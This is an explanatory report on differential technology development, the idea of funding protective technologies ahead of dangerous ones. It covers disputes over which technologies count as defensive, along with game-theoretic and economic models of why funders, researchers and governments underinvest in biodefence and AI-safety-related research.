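# Coordinating funders, researchers and governments to favour defensive technology

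## What steering technology toward defence means and who would have to act together

Differential technology development means influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangerous ones they guard against. For example, a broad vaccine helps far more if it exists before someone engineers a new virus than if it follows a few years later. Advocates of this approach assume that people will keep inventing things, including dangerous ones, but can still change the timing. They focus mostly on artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered pathogens. They address foundations, government agencies, companies, scientists and legislators, because none of these groups alone decides what research happens.

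### The principle and its offshoots

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the idea, developed it because he thought bans were weak. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance probably cannot stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfectly enforced ban may be enough to control ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could end humanity if the banned technology is a weapon that copies itself in the wild. He therefore proposed influencing the speed and order of development, to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

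Bostrom restated the principle in 2019, in a paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some future invention may devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance become much stronger. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, compares the two versions. The later one refers to development rather than implementation, and among dangerous technologies it singles out those that raise existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent collapse. Nielsen finds Bostrom too dismissive of bans, which can be worth having even if they are imperfect, just as a house lock is worth having even though it will not stop a determined burglar. He also doubts that the distinction between protective and dangerous technologies is clear enough to guide funding, since informed people disagree about which side a missile shield falls on.

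"Beneficial technology" is too broad a category to plan with. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) narrows it to three types of technology that reduce a specific risk. Sandberg, a co-author of that paper, gives examples in a chapter also titled *Differential Technology Development*. Defensive technology, such as new encryption that can withstand a quantum computer, lowers the risk from another technology without changing that technology. Safety technology modifies the risky technology itself, as with permissive action links, the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Substitute technology provides the same benefit at less risk, like the chemicals that replaced ozone-depleting ones.

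The three types of technology require cooperation from different people. Outsiders can design quantum-safe encryption without help from the builders of quantum computers, although everyone with secrets to keep must then install it. A safety technology works only if whoever holds the risky technology adopts it, and they may not want to. Sandberg recounts that the American military resented the locks on its nuclear weapons, took years to put them into use, and may have set the codes to a row of zeros. Developers of a substitute must persuade customers of the existing product to switch.

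Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, turned the principle into a programme in a 2023 essay. He called it d/acc, where the d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. The name is a response to e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants all technology to advance faster. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) restated the core idea, which is to build technologies that shift the balance between attack and defence toward defence without handing more power to central authorities. His examples include air filtering, open-source vaccines, secure software and tools for judging information. The condition about power sets him apart from people who would accept tight central control for the sake of safety. He argues that central authorities are often themselves the source of risk, and cites the World Health Organization's failure for years to acknowledge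 that Covid spreads through the air.

Buterin distrusts restraint, meaning a deliberate decision not to develop, fund or publish a technology, or to delay it. He thinks restraint cannot last because whoever cheats gets ahead. Critics in AI safety told him that speeding up good technologies would not be enough if superintelligent AI were only a few years away, and in 2025 he partly agreed. He favoured legal liability for AI harms and, if that proved too weak, would support a mechanism able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Even the programme most devoted to acceleration therefore includes a possible slowdown, which would need far more international agreement than the rest of the programme.

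The case for steering technology rests on Buterin's 2023 claim that "we need active human intention to choose the directions that we want" because maximising profit will not find them automatically. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, quotes the passage and agrees that society often undersupplies safety and security, but observes that Buterin does not really specify what changes to markets would fix this. Buterin's 2025 essay partly fills this gap, arguing that products that avoid central points of control are often hard to charge for and so need money from outside the market. The claim about markets applies to protection whose benefits reach people who never paid, not to products such as door locks and antivirus software, which companies sell at a profit.

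### Who pays for research, and who decides

Alongside his 2002 definition, Bostrom wrote that how far we can affect the sequence of technologies depends on "how we define 'we'", which matters a good deal for coordination.

If "we" means whoever pays for research and development (R&D), it is mostly business. In the United States, business paid for 75% of R&D in 2023, according to *New Report Reviews Changing R&D Landscape* (2025), a digest of official statistics from FABBS, a federation of scientific societies. Total US spending that year was $937 billion, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from the federal statistics agency NCSES. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that business carried out 73% of its members' R&D in 2024, up from 67% in 2010. World spending may have reached $3.8 trillion. The OECD percentages measure who carries out the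 research, but who pays matters more for steering it.

Government is the second-largest funder of American R&D, but businesses outspend it four to one, according to *Repurposing Grand Challenges in Tumultuous Times* in Issues in Science and Technology. That ratio implies a government share of about 19%. The same article puts philanthropy's share of American basic and applied research and development at as much as 17%. This cannot be a share of all R&D, because business and government together leave only about 6% for universities, states and all charities. The figure may hold for some narrower total, and is best read as an upper limit.

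Universities are the exception to business dominance, and much early protective research starts there. NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds* puts university research at $117.7 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. The federal government paid 55% of it and the universities themselves 26%. Nonprofit organisations paid 6% and business 5%. (Issues in Science and Technology also asserts that industry supports more basic research at universities than federal agencies do. With business paying a tenth of what the federal government pays for university research of all kinds, that is very hard to believe.)

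Governments steer less of this money than the totals suggest. OECD's *Government support for business R&D approaches record highs* (2026) reports that tax incentives now make up 60% of government support for business R&D, up from 28% in 2004. Tax relief generally rewards whatever research a company has chosen to do. The research budgets that governments direct fell by 4.1% in real terms across the OECD in 2024, with energy and environment down 8.0% and defence up 1.2%. "Defence" in these statistics means military research, including weapons, so the figure doesn't measure spending on defensive technology.

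Funding is only one way to steer technology. Funders choose topics, attach conditions such as data sharing, and decide between push funding, which pays for effort in advance, and pull funding, which promises payment for a result. But they cannot control how others spend their money. Sandberg notes that after a 1996 law barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, private funders and several states paid for the work and the field continued. Funders also depend on researchers for frank advice about what is feasible and what is dangerous, and on governments to approve the finished product and sometimes to buy it.

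Researchers pick problems, see early what a result might make possible, and decide whether to publish. But academic research also follows funding "readily (perhaps too readily)", as Sandberg puts it, which limits their independence. A biologist who moves into pandemic defence needs to know that grants will still exist in five years, and one who holds back a risky result needs some assurance that a rival will not publish it next month and take the credit.

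Only policymakers can regulate, set liability rules, issue secrecy orders, direct public purchasing and make treaties. But they usually lack knowledge when it would be most useful. Sandberg cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people rarely understand a technology while it is still young enough to shape. So legislators need warnings from researchers, who may lose funding for giving them.

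Sandberg argues that funders, researchers and governments need not all agree before a protective project can start. If ten funders each have a one-in-five chance of recognising a good project, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Restraint, however, requires every actor to hold back. If ten laboratories each have a one-in-five chance of misjudging a harmful experiment as safe, the chance that at least one runs it is also about 89%. The danger grows with the number of actors who can take a harmful step alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Both figures assume that the ten judge independently, but funders who read the same reports and watch one another do not. The case for needing only one willing party is also strong for research but weak for everything after it, because a funder who can start a vaccine project alone can seldom test, license,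 manufacture and distribute the vaccine alone.

### Free riding and waiting for others

Protective research often yields a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it. Bostrom applied the term to the reduction of existential risk as a whole. A country that pays for early detection of outbreaks also protects its neighbours, so each country has a reason to free ride by letting others pay.

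Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies, too, have an incentive to under-invest in safety when customers cannot find out how safe a product is, and that failures can also hurt people who never bought it. Repeated dealings with customers and regulators give a firm a reason to invest more in safety, at least if it looks far enough ahead.

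Such situations are coordination problems in the broad sense, because each party's sensible choice, made separately, leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. Two simple games illustrate different kinds of coordination problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two arrested suspects gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both stayed silent than if both confessed. In an assurance game, each party is glad to do its share provided the other does too.

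Suppose two foundations, A and B, are each deciding whether to spend 3 units on protective research. In the first version, every contribution is useful by itself and gives each foundation 2 units of benefit. In the second version, the project succeeds only if both contribute, in which case each receives 4 units of benefit. The table shows A's benefit minus its cost, and B's results mirror A's.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's result in the prisoner's dilemma | A's result in the assurance game |
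|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Pays | 1 | 1 |
| Pays | Does not pay | −1 | −3 |
| Does not pay | Pays | 2 | 0 |
| Does not pay | Does not pay | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by keeping its money whatever B does. If B pays, A gets 2 by keeping its money and 1 by paying; if B doesn't pay, A gets 0 by keeping its money and −1 by paying. The same is true for B, so both keep their money and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had paid. A promise to pay doesn't change this unless something enforces it or the two expect to meet again often enough that cheating now would leave them worse off later.

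In the assurance game, A wants to pay if B pays and to hold back if B holds back. Both outcomes are stable, so the result depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will pay with probability *p*, A's expected gain from paying is *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3, which is positive only when *p* is above three quarters. A foundation that is 70% sure its partner will pay will sensibly stay out, even though both want the project to happen.

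Outsiders have trouble telling whether funders, researchers and governments are free-riding or waiting for others to commit, because in both cases no one acts. Their own explanations are not reliable either, since a funder that intends to free-ride can always say it is waiting.

### Coordinated intention

Many people would have to share the "active human intention" that Buterin asks for. In work that began in the early 1990s, the philosopher Michael Bratman set out conditions for two people to share an intention, using the example of painting a house together. Each must intend that they paint it, and must intend to do so partly because of the other's intention and through detailed plans that fit together. All of this must also be common knowledge between them. If one means to paint the whole house red and the other means to paint it blue, both intend to paint it together, but they do not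 yet share an intention because their plans conflict.

People can act together for different reasons. Of two people painting together, one may want a new colour and the other may want to cover the mildew. The same is true in technology policy. Issues in Science and Technology describes how ARPA-E, the American agency for advanced energy research, draws support from defence hawks, climate advocates and people worried about economic competitiveness, who have very different views of why the work matters.

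From here on, coordinated intention means that several organisations hold the same goal, know that the others hold it, and fit their plans together to reach it. This definition adapts Bratman's account, which is a stretch because he had in mind small groups with no one in authority over the rest, whereas ministries change hands at elections and foundations change presidents. For organisations, the evidence of such an intention has to come from conduct, such as changing a budget when a partner changes its own.

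Actual cases of coordination come in three strengths. In the weakest, actors have similar aims but pursue them separately, which falls short of the definition. Buterin writes that people who had worked on defensive technologies for years were increasingly aware of each other's work by the time of a d/acc gathering in late 2024. Before they knew of each other's work, they were pushing in the same direction, but if one had left, the others would not have changed their plans.

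In moderately strong coordination, actors adjust their plans to one another without taking on obligations to each other. The American chip industry did this from 1992, when its research consortium organised the first national technology roadmap for semiconductors. Rival manufacturers could then plan around a shared view of what had to be developed next, and the consortium funded university research useful to all of them.

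Binding commitments are the strongest form of coordination, because contracts, laws and treaties make it harder to withdraw. Each of China's manufacturing innovation centres has between ten and twenty partners that hold equity in it and fund its operations, and the centres require competitors to share knowledge in a structured way. Philosophers disagree about whether sharing an intention always creates such obligations. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who commit jointly thereby owe it to each other to do their part, while Michael Bratman thinks people can share an intention without owing each other anything. For research policy, it is safer to adopt Bratman's view and check separately for obligations, since many joint declarations create none.

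How strong a group needs to be depends on the game its members are in. In an assurance game, a common roadmap backed by visible spending may raise every funder's confidence that the others will contribute above the three-quarters threshold, so that they cooperate without a contract. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same roadmap mainly shows each funder what it can leave the others to pay for.

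## Why people disagree about which technologies are defensive

A shared roadmap helps funders only if they agree about what belongs on it. Nielsen finds that well-informed people often disagree. When he raises an example he considers ambiguous, many tell him the answer is obvious, but some think the technology is defensive and others think it is offensive. This worries him because funders have begun to pay for differential technology development, and funding guided by a poor definition could create more danger than it removes. His evidence comes from conversations, not a survey, so it cannot show how common such disagreements are.

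### Five hard cases

A second-strike force is a nuclear arsenal that can survive an attack and hit back. Some people call it offensive because it can devastate another country, while others call it defensive because it is meant to deter anyone from using nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks the right label may depend on factors such as the owning country's military doctrine, its relations with other countries and how easily it could use the same weapons to strike first.

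People disagree even about missile shields, which look more clearly defensive. Ronald Reagan proposed his "Star Wars" programme to protect the United States from long-range missiles, but many analysts thought it would make nuclear war more likely. In a simplified example, two countries have 100 missiles each, and one builds a shield that can stop ten. If the other country launches all 100, 90 get through. But if the shield's owner attacks first and destroys 90 of its rival's missiles on the ground, the shield can stop the remaining ten. The shield therefore helps its owner most in a first strike, and a rival that understands this may act rashly before the shield is finished.

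People disagree about brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a computer, because they disagree about who would control them. Supporters hope the devices will strengthen human thinking enough to keep up with superintelligent AI. Critics fear that companies or governments could use them to influence or dominate their users. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, is still unsure whether they would make matters better or worse. His earlier notes list what the answer depends on, such as who owns the devices, how secure they are and whether open-source versions exist. Developers make these choices as they build the devices, so a funder could sensibly support one design and oppose another.

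Vaccines are the standard example of a defensive technology, and Nielsen thinks they are clearly protective on balance. However, a government could deny a vaccine to a group it wanted to harm, or develop one as part of a biological weapons programme to protect its own side. He points to accounts, some of them disputed, of invaders who deliberately infected native populations with smallpox while relying on their own immunity.

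The fifth case is geoengineering, or deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. Many people see it as a possible defence against climate change, but Bostrom's 2019 paper listed it among the technologies to avoid. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Bostrom warned only against forms that would let random individuals drastically alter the climate. An international programme would avoid that problem but still face an objection from Alan Robock, an expert on particles in the upper atmosphere, who warns that geoengineering could disrupt the Indian monsoon and with it the food supply of a large population.

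### Superintelligence as a protective technology

Superintelligence is an even harder case. *Existential Risks*, the Bostrom paper that introduced the principle, put it among the technologies most worth promoting, along with surveillance and the enhancement of human intelligence. Bostrom acknowledged that superintelligence was dangerous, but thought people would have to face those dangers eventually and that having it early would help with other threats. For instance, it could advise on policy and shorten the period between the invention of destructive self-copying nanobots and the deployment of defences against them. Nanotechnology, if it came first, would do little to make superintelligence safer.

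Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make the situation worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He also wonders whether people classify technologies by whichever danger is getting attention, which in 2002 was often nanotechnology and is now AI. Bostrom expected surveillance to reduce risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk unless someone finds a way to limit the watchers' power.

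Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a superintelligence aligned with human interests could help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons. His calculations, though, rest mostly on medical benefits. If superintelligence raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would lengthen the average life unless the chance that it killed everyone exceeded about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. This counts only people alive today. Anyone who also counts future generations will weigh extinction far more heavily, so two people could accept all of Bostrom's numbers and still disagree about whether to speed the technology up.

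Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom recommends developing advanced AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whom he cites as opponents, want a global ban. Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationist position "abhorrent" in present circumstances and says Bostrom's paper shocked people who knew him as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk.

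People disagree even about whether research on making AI safe is defensive. Sandberg regards alignment research, which tries to make AI systems well-behaved by design, as a very clear application of the principle, because powerful AI would probably be disastrous if it arrived before that research succeeded. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much of this work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. The techniques that stop a chatbot from insulting its users also make it a better product, which brings in money for more powerful systems. Sandberg and Nielsen reach different conclusions because they fear different things. Alignment research protects people if the main danger is that AI escapes human control, but if the main danger is that an obedient AI could teach anyone to build a terrible weapon, the research leaves that danger in place and may bring it closer.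 AI tools that find flaws in software are also hard to classify, since both attackers and defenders can use them.

### Too early to know, too late to change

Waiting for better evidence creates a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. By the time people know what a new technology does, they have built factories, habits and laws around it, which makes it hard to change course. Sandberg describes how an early technology becomes entrenched by attracting investment, setting the standard for later products, gaining users who draw in more users, and influencing the regulations that govern its successors.

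Refrigerators illustrate both halves of the dilemma. Manufacturers replaced ammonia with CFCs, a substitute technology in this report's terms. Nielsen counts this as a case of the market reducing risk, since the danger to the customer fell. But CFCs turned out to destroy the ozone layer, and governments then had to make a worldwide industry stop using them. A funder conscientiously looking for protective technology when refrigerators used ammonia might well have paid for CFCs. The inventors of asbestos, DDT and leaded petrol also meant to help people, as Nielsen notes, and early critics had little success because the benefits seemed large and the harms were easy to contest.

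Experts who are looking for danger can miss it too. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him that the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers then translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project. Sandberg tells this story alongside one about Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun. When someone asked Maxim whether his gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. Maxim had a product to sell, whereas the censors had every reason to judge correctly. Sandberg chose both stories because they are failures, so they can't show how often such forecasts succeed.

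Basic research may be the hardest to classify. Nielsen argues that any sufficiently deep understanding of nature is dual use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. Gene therapy needs viruses that can enter human cells without provoking the immune system, and someone who learned to design them would also know a good deal about designing a pandemic. Quantum mechanics led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons. A funder can judge a finished air filter more easily than physics or biology research that could lead to many different products.

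### When foresight works

Some technologies are still easy to judge. Nielsen accepts that flame-retardant building materials and better aircraft safety engineering clearly reduce risk, and Sandberg says the same of solar power. Nielsen's easy cases may be so much easier than his nuclear ones because fire and metal fatigue do not adapt to a new safety measure, whereas an opposing army or a hacker does. But he points out that the principle is meant to guide long-run investment in new technologies, where easy cases are scarcer.

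Sandberg suggests three conditions under which people can anticipate a technology's effects well enough to act:

- The risk comes from a defining feature. Physicists could tell long before anyone built a nuclear bomb that it would be far more destructive than ordinary explosives, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Likewise, research that makes a dangerous virus more transmissible carries an obvious risk of accident and misuse.
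- The technology improves in small steps. People who had seen earlier language software could predict that larger models would produce more convincing scams. The steady fall in the cost of reading DNA suggests that keeping one's genome private will become nearly impossible.
- The technology spreads slowly or unevenly. Car makers could watch how people were dying in cars and add safety features in response.

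These are plausible generalisations from a few examples, and Sandberg does not test them against a larger set. They are also more useful for identifying hazards than protections. For protections, he borrows three other conditions from research on technological fixes. The technology should act directly on the cause of the problem, people should be able to measure its success without arguing about values, and it should improve on something that already exists. A vaccine against a known virus does well on all three. A brain-computer interface does badly on the second, since people disagree about whether changing human abilities is good. A missile shield does badly on the first, because much of its effect depends on the behaviour of frightened governments.

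Sandberg also thinks people disagree more about whether a technology is good than about what makes it safer. This is probably true of seat belts and screening orders for synthetic DNA, but it is less true of alignment research, on which he and Nielsen disagree.

Nielsen proposes that funders treat the classification as provisional, reassess it regularly and get independent opinions from varied sources. He wants more historical studies of technologies with surprising consequences and wonders whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could help. Markets need questions with a clear answer by a fixed date, such as "Will anyone outside the project reproduce this virus by 2030?", so people could not bet directly on whether a device will reduce existential risk. Reassessment helps with the Collingridge dilemma only if funders can still stop a project when its classification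 changes, which makes it harder to offer long commitments to the researchers who need them.

### Who uses the label, and what defence makes possible

Funding for defensive technology gives applicants a reason to describe their work as defensive, and a vague definition makes that description hard to challenge. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that AI companies have an incentive to "safetywash" their work and to present themselves as capable stewards of safety. People inside leading companies have told him that all the important safety research happens there or with their partners, and he thinks many of them sincerely believe this but are wrong. If funders accept what these insiders say, the companies end up judging which research counts as protective, including research that might hurt their business.

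Start-up programmes have similar incentives. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, an online essay, describes defensive acceleration as the "north star / marketing spin" of a programme run by the British start-up investor Entrepreneur First. This jibe is not evidence of misuse, because a programme can use a slogan to attract applicants and still choose good projects. Interest groups can also exploit the label "dangerous". Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, and Sandberg attributes the ban largely to lobbying by the dairy industry.

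Honest defensive work can also create hazards. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American media and political offices, killing five people. The FBI said in 2008 that it believed the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax expert in the US Army's biodefence programme. Nielsen uses the case to ask whether such programmes do more good than harm, although he grants that they may have prevented much worse attacks. He also describes researchers who looked for animal viruses capable of starting a pandemic and published a list of them ranked by threat. Companies that make synthetic DNA need lists of dangerous sequences to refuse suspicious orders, but those lists don't need to be public. The SecureDNA project has built a prototype screening system that uses encryption. One aim of such designs is to keep the list secret even from the people who use it.

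A defence that works as intended may still encourage aggression. *Beyond Defensive Technology* gives the example of a country with better bunkers, which may be more willing to start a war because its people are safer. Its enemies may attack early for the same reason. The essay defines defensive technologies as those that preserve the status quo, so their value depends on what they preserve. AI models that resist tampering protect the public from criminals, but they would also help a dictator whose subjects were trying to disable the software monitoring them. One remedy the essay considers is a bunker that destroys itself if its owner illegitimately starts a war, though it concedes that few organisations would accept equipment with such a built-in weakness.

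### How much agreement joint action needs

Funders can cooperate without sharing a general theory of defence, as long as they agree on a particular project, its design and its conditions. A health ministry and an army could fund the same vaccine for different reasons if both accept the rules about who gets the doses. Two funders may never agree on whether brain-computer interfaces are defensive, but they could still agree to support only open designs with strong security.

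Sandberg points out that one willing funder is enough to start a project. This is reassuring only if the project is protective. If nine funders correctly judge that a supposed defence is dangerous, the tenth can still pay for it, and the unilateralist's curse applies again. Restraint requires everyone to hold back, and it is hardest to agree on when some people want the technology for protection. Bostrom, for example, wants superintelligence for this reason.

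Long joint programmes also require partners to keep agreeing that the project is protective. In the assurance game described earlier, the foundation should pay only if it is more than 75% sure that its partner will. Suppose it is 80% sure that the partner will still consider the project protective when the money is due. If the partner does, the foundation is 90% sure that it will pay, and if the partner doesn't, it won't pay. The chance that the partner pays is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, so the foundation doesn't pay. Regular reassessment could add to these doubts unless the partners agree in advance who will do it and which findings would end the funding.

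## Economic models of why protective research is underfunded

Funders who agree about which technologies are protective may still decline to pay for them. Suppose ten funders can each spend 1 million on a shared defence, and every million spent gives each of the ten 0.3 million worth of protection. If all ten paid, each would receive 3 million worth of protection for 1 million and come out 2 million ahead. But as in the prisoner's dilemma between two foundations, nobody pays if each decides separately, because a funder gets back only 0.3 million of every million it spends.

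The ten could sign an agreement, but they would have trouble enforcing it. If one stopped paying, the other nine could threaten to stop too, but carrying out the threat would hurt them. Each would still gain 1.7 million by continuing (nine times 0.3, minus 1) and nothing by stopping. The economist Scott Barrett describes this problem in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). The more countries that supply a public good, the more they lose by withdrawing it to punish one defector, and the less anyone believes the threat. For example, other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases after the United States declined to ratify it.

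With these numbers, the agreement is stable only with four members. Each member pays 1 million and receives 1.2 million. If one left, the other three would receive only 0.9 million each, so they would stop paying, and the one that left would lose its gain of 0.2 million. With five or more members, the rest would keep paying if one left, so a member gains by leaving. An agreement of four produces a net gain of 8 million out of a possible 20 million, and most of it goes to the six funders who pay nothing.

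All-or-nothing projects can be easier to fund, because a contributor may know that the project will fail without its money. It also helps if one party gains much more than the rest. Barrett thinks a polio vaccine was worth its full cost to the United States alone, and an American charity, the March of Dimes, funded the research on the two vaccines that the whole world went on to use. When a project is worth its cost to a group of countries but not to any one of them, he still expects it to go ahead if they can coordinate their payments, as European governments did for the particle physics laboratory CERN. Vaccines for tropical diseases are harder to fund, because the countries that would benefit most are poor. In 2000, according to figures he cites, about 10% of global research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that falls on the world's poorest people.

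### Total effort, best effort and weakest link

The ten-funder example assumes that contributions simply add up, but Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) that they often do not. For some public goods, only the largest contribution counts, as when several teams look for the same cure. For others, only the smallest counts, as when each household maintains its own stretch of a sea wall. Most protective technologies involve all three kinds of public good at different stages.

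| | Total effort counts | Best single effort counts | Weakest effort counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Vaccinating people to slow an outbreak | Inventing the vaccine | Eradicating the disease everywhere |
| Disease surveillance | Tracking how a known disease spreads | Developing a test for it | Noticing a new outbreak wherever it starts |
| Software patching | Searching a program for flaws | Writing the patch | Installing it on every machine in a network |

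The SARS outbreak shows why surveillance is partly a weakest-link problem. Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret, and the disease spread around the world within weeks. International rules at the time required them to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Better laboratories in other countries could not make up for the missing report.

Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* examines how much each party contributes when security depends on total effort, the best effort or the weakest effort, with computer security as the main example. Suppose two firms share a network. Alone, firm A would put 8 hours a week into security and firm B would put in 3. If total effort or the best effort determines how safe the network is, the firm with the most to gain relative to its costs does everything. Here A does its 8 hours and B does nothing, because A's work already gives B more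 security than it would have provided alone. If the weakest effort determines how safe the network is, A has no reason to do more than B's 3 hours, so the firm with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level.

If firms' costs vary, adding more firms makes a system more reliable when reliability depends on their total effort, because a larger group is more likely to include one that can do the work cheaply. It makes the system less reliable when reliability depends on the weakest effort, because a larger group is also more likely to include one that finds the work very expensive.

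Hirshleifer found that underfunding tends to be mildest for weakest-link goods and worst for best-effort goods. A firm that cuts corners on a weakest-link good also lowers its own protection, so it cannot rely on the others' efforts. Varian shows that firms with identical costs and benefits can reach the ideal level of effort without outside help. Barrett is more pessimistic about defence against bioterrorism because countries are far from identical. He treats this defence as a weakest-link good, since a pathogen released in one country endangers all the others. Each country receives only a fraction of the benefit of preventing an attack and cannot count on the rest to prevent one. He therefore expects countries to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage at home, such as by stockpiling vaccines.

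A rich country may gain more from paying for its neighbour's laboratories than from improving its own. In *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods*, Barbieri and Malueg (2019) studied contributors who do not know one another's costs, and found that lowering even one contributor's likely costs benefits everyone. For software, this favours making patches cheap and easy to install over making them more sophisticated.

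Varian also adds an attacker, whose effort cancels out some of the defender's. If the defender's costs are lower than the attacker's, relative to what each stands to gain, the defender needs to do only enough to deter an attack. If the defender's costs are higher, it has to do all it can, and the attacker keeps trying. Research that makes defence cheaper can therefore have a large effect if it moves a defender from the second situation to the first. Otherwise its effect is small.

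### When everyone waits for everyone else

Suppose a new kind of vaccine can reach patients only if a funder, a research team and a regulator all do their part. The regulator's part might be to design a trial procedure for a vaccine that does not yet exist. Each party gains 3 if all three act. A party that acts when another does not loses 1 in wasted effort. A party that does nothing gets 0 whatever the others do, so it cannot free ride on their work.

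If the funder thinks the research team and the regulator will each act with probability *p*, independently of each other, the chance that both act is *p*². The funder's expected gain from acting is 3*p*² − (1 − *p*²), or 4*p*² − 1, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. At 60% the funder expects to gain 0.44, and at 40% it expects to lose 0.36. The same calculation applies to the research team and the regulator. The threshold is lower than in the earlier example of two foundations, even though there are more parties, because the loss from a failed attempt is much smaller here relative to the gain from success. With the same gains and losses, five parties would each need to be 71% sure of every other party, and ten would need to be 86% sure.

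These thresholds fall if some parties tie their decisions together. If the regulator is certain to act whenever the research team does, the funder needs only a 25% chance that the team will act. Acting one after another in public also helps. A funder who has already seen the other two act will certainly pay, so the research team can safely go second and the regulator first. Varian reaches a similar result for weakest-link goods, where taking turns leads the parties to the best level they could sustain separately. The reasoning holds only if each party is sure of what the others want, since a regulator that suspects the funder will lose interest still has a reason to wait.

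### When customers can see the danger

Companies often pay for safety without any agreement to do so, because dangerous products drive customers away. Nielsen calls this feedback the safety loop. His best example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in the first year, the aircraft never really recovered, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer ones. The crashes were public, and airlines could buy from other manufacturers. Government helped too, since British investigators traced later Comet crashes to metal fatigue. Nielsen thinks the loop is weaker for cars, which are far more dangerous than planes but whose makers face much less public scrutiny than Boeing.

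The loop works badly when harm falls on people who did not buy the product, takes a long time to appear, is hard to measure or is spread thinly over many people. It also works badly when nobody can establish a right to compensation. Economists often call all of these problems externalities, meaning costs that fall on someone outside the transaction, but Nielsen considers this far too simple. For example, a building material that causes cancer thirty years later may harm the person who chose it, and that person learns of the danger too late to buy something else.

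Protection against engineered pandemics suffers from most of these problems. Most victims of an escaped virus would have no connection to the laboratory that made it, and they might never find out where it came from. A company that checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences cannot prove to its customers that it prevented a pandemic. People had to develop remedies for problems such as acid rain and ozone depletion largely outside the market. Economists tend to favour taxing the harm, so that whoever causes it pays, but someone must first be able to measure it.

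### Which problems researchers choose

Even a generous research budget can go to the wrong problems. Economists have built several models of how companies and scientists choose what to work on, and the models' conclusions depend heavily on assumptions about profits, rivals and duplicated work.

Daron Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, argues that profit margins pull research away from prevention because cures appear to earn higher margins, even where prevention would do society more good. One of his examples is Yervoy, a melanoma drug approved in 2011 that extends life by about four months and sold for $120,000 per course of four doses. He also mentions coordination failures, but concentrates on margins and on side effects for third parties because economists can estimate both. A government could use those estimates to correct the distortions without guessing which invention will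 succeed. His own estimates are rough.

Competition creates a different problem. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that firms race to complete easy projects of lower value, and take on difficult ones when they can keep a larger share of the benefits. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, give the example of a vaccine worth 10 and a drug worth 6 against the same disease. Whichever is developed second loses half its value, because the first has already dealt with part of the problem. Developing the vaccine first is therefore worth 10 + 3 = 13 to society, while developing the drug first is worth 6 + 5 = 11.

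Suppose that the drug is twice as easy to invent and that a short delay costs nothing. If two firms both work on the vaccine, each expects half of the 13, or 6.5. A firm that switches to the drug beats its rival two times in three. If it wins, it earns 6 and has a half chance at the second prize of 5. If it loses, it has a half chance at the second prize of 3. Switching is therefore worth about 6.2, so both firms stay with the vaccine. With four firms, staying is worth 13 ÷ 4, or 3.25, while switching is worth 3.35. The vaccine is still better for society, but some firms now leave for the drug because each has too little chance of winning the second prize.

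A general increase in rewards can speed up research while making its direction worse, since higher rewards attract more firms to the race. Bryan and colleagues note that even a large nonprofit that joins the race to develop a vaccine may push commercial firms toward quick projects. To isolate the effect of the race, they assume that inventors earn everything their inventions are worth to society. When they applied the model to the first six months of the Covid pandemic, before large government subsidies took effect, they estimated that a planner acting for society would have had 74% more firms working on vaccines. Racing accounted for only a small part of that gap, most of which arose because vaccine makers could not capture the full social value of a vaccine.

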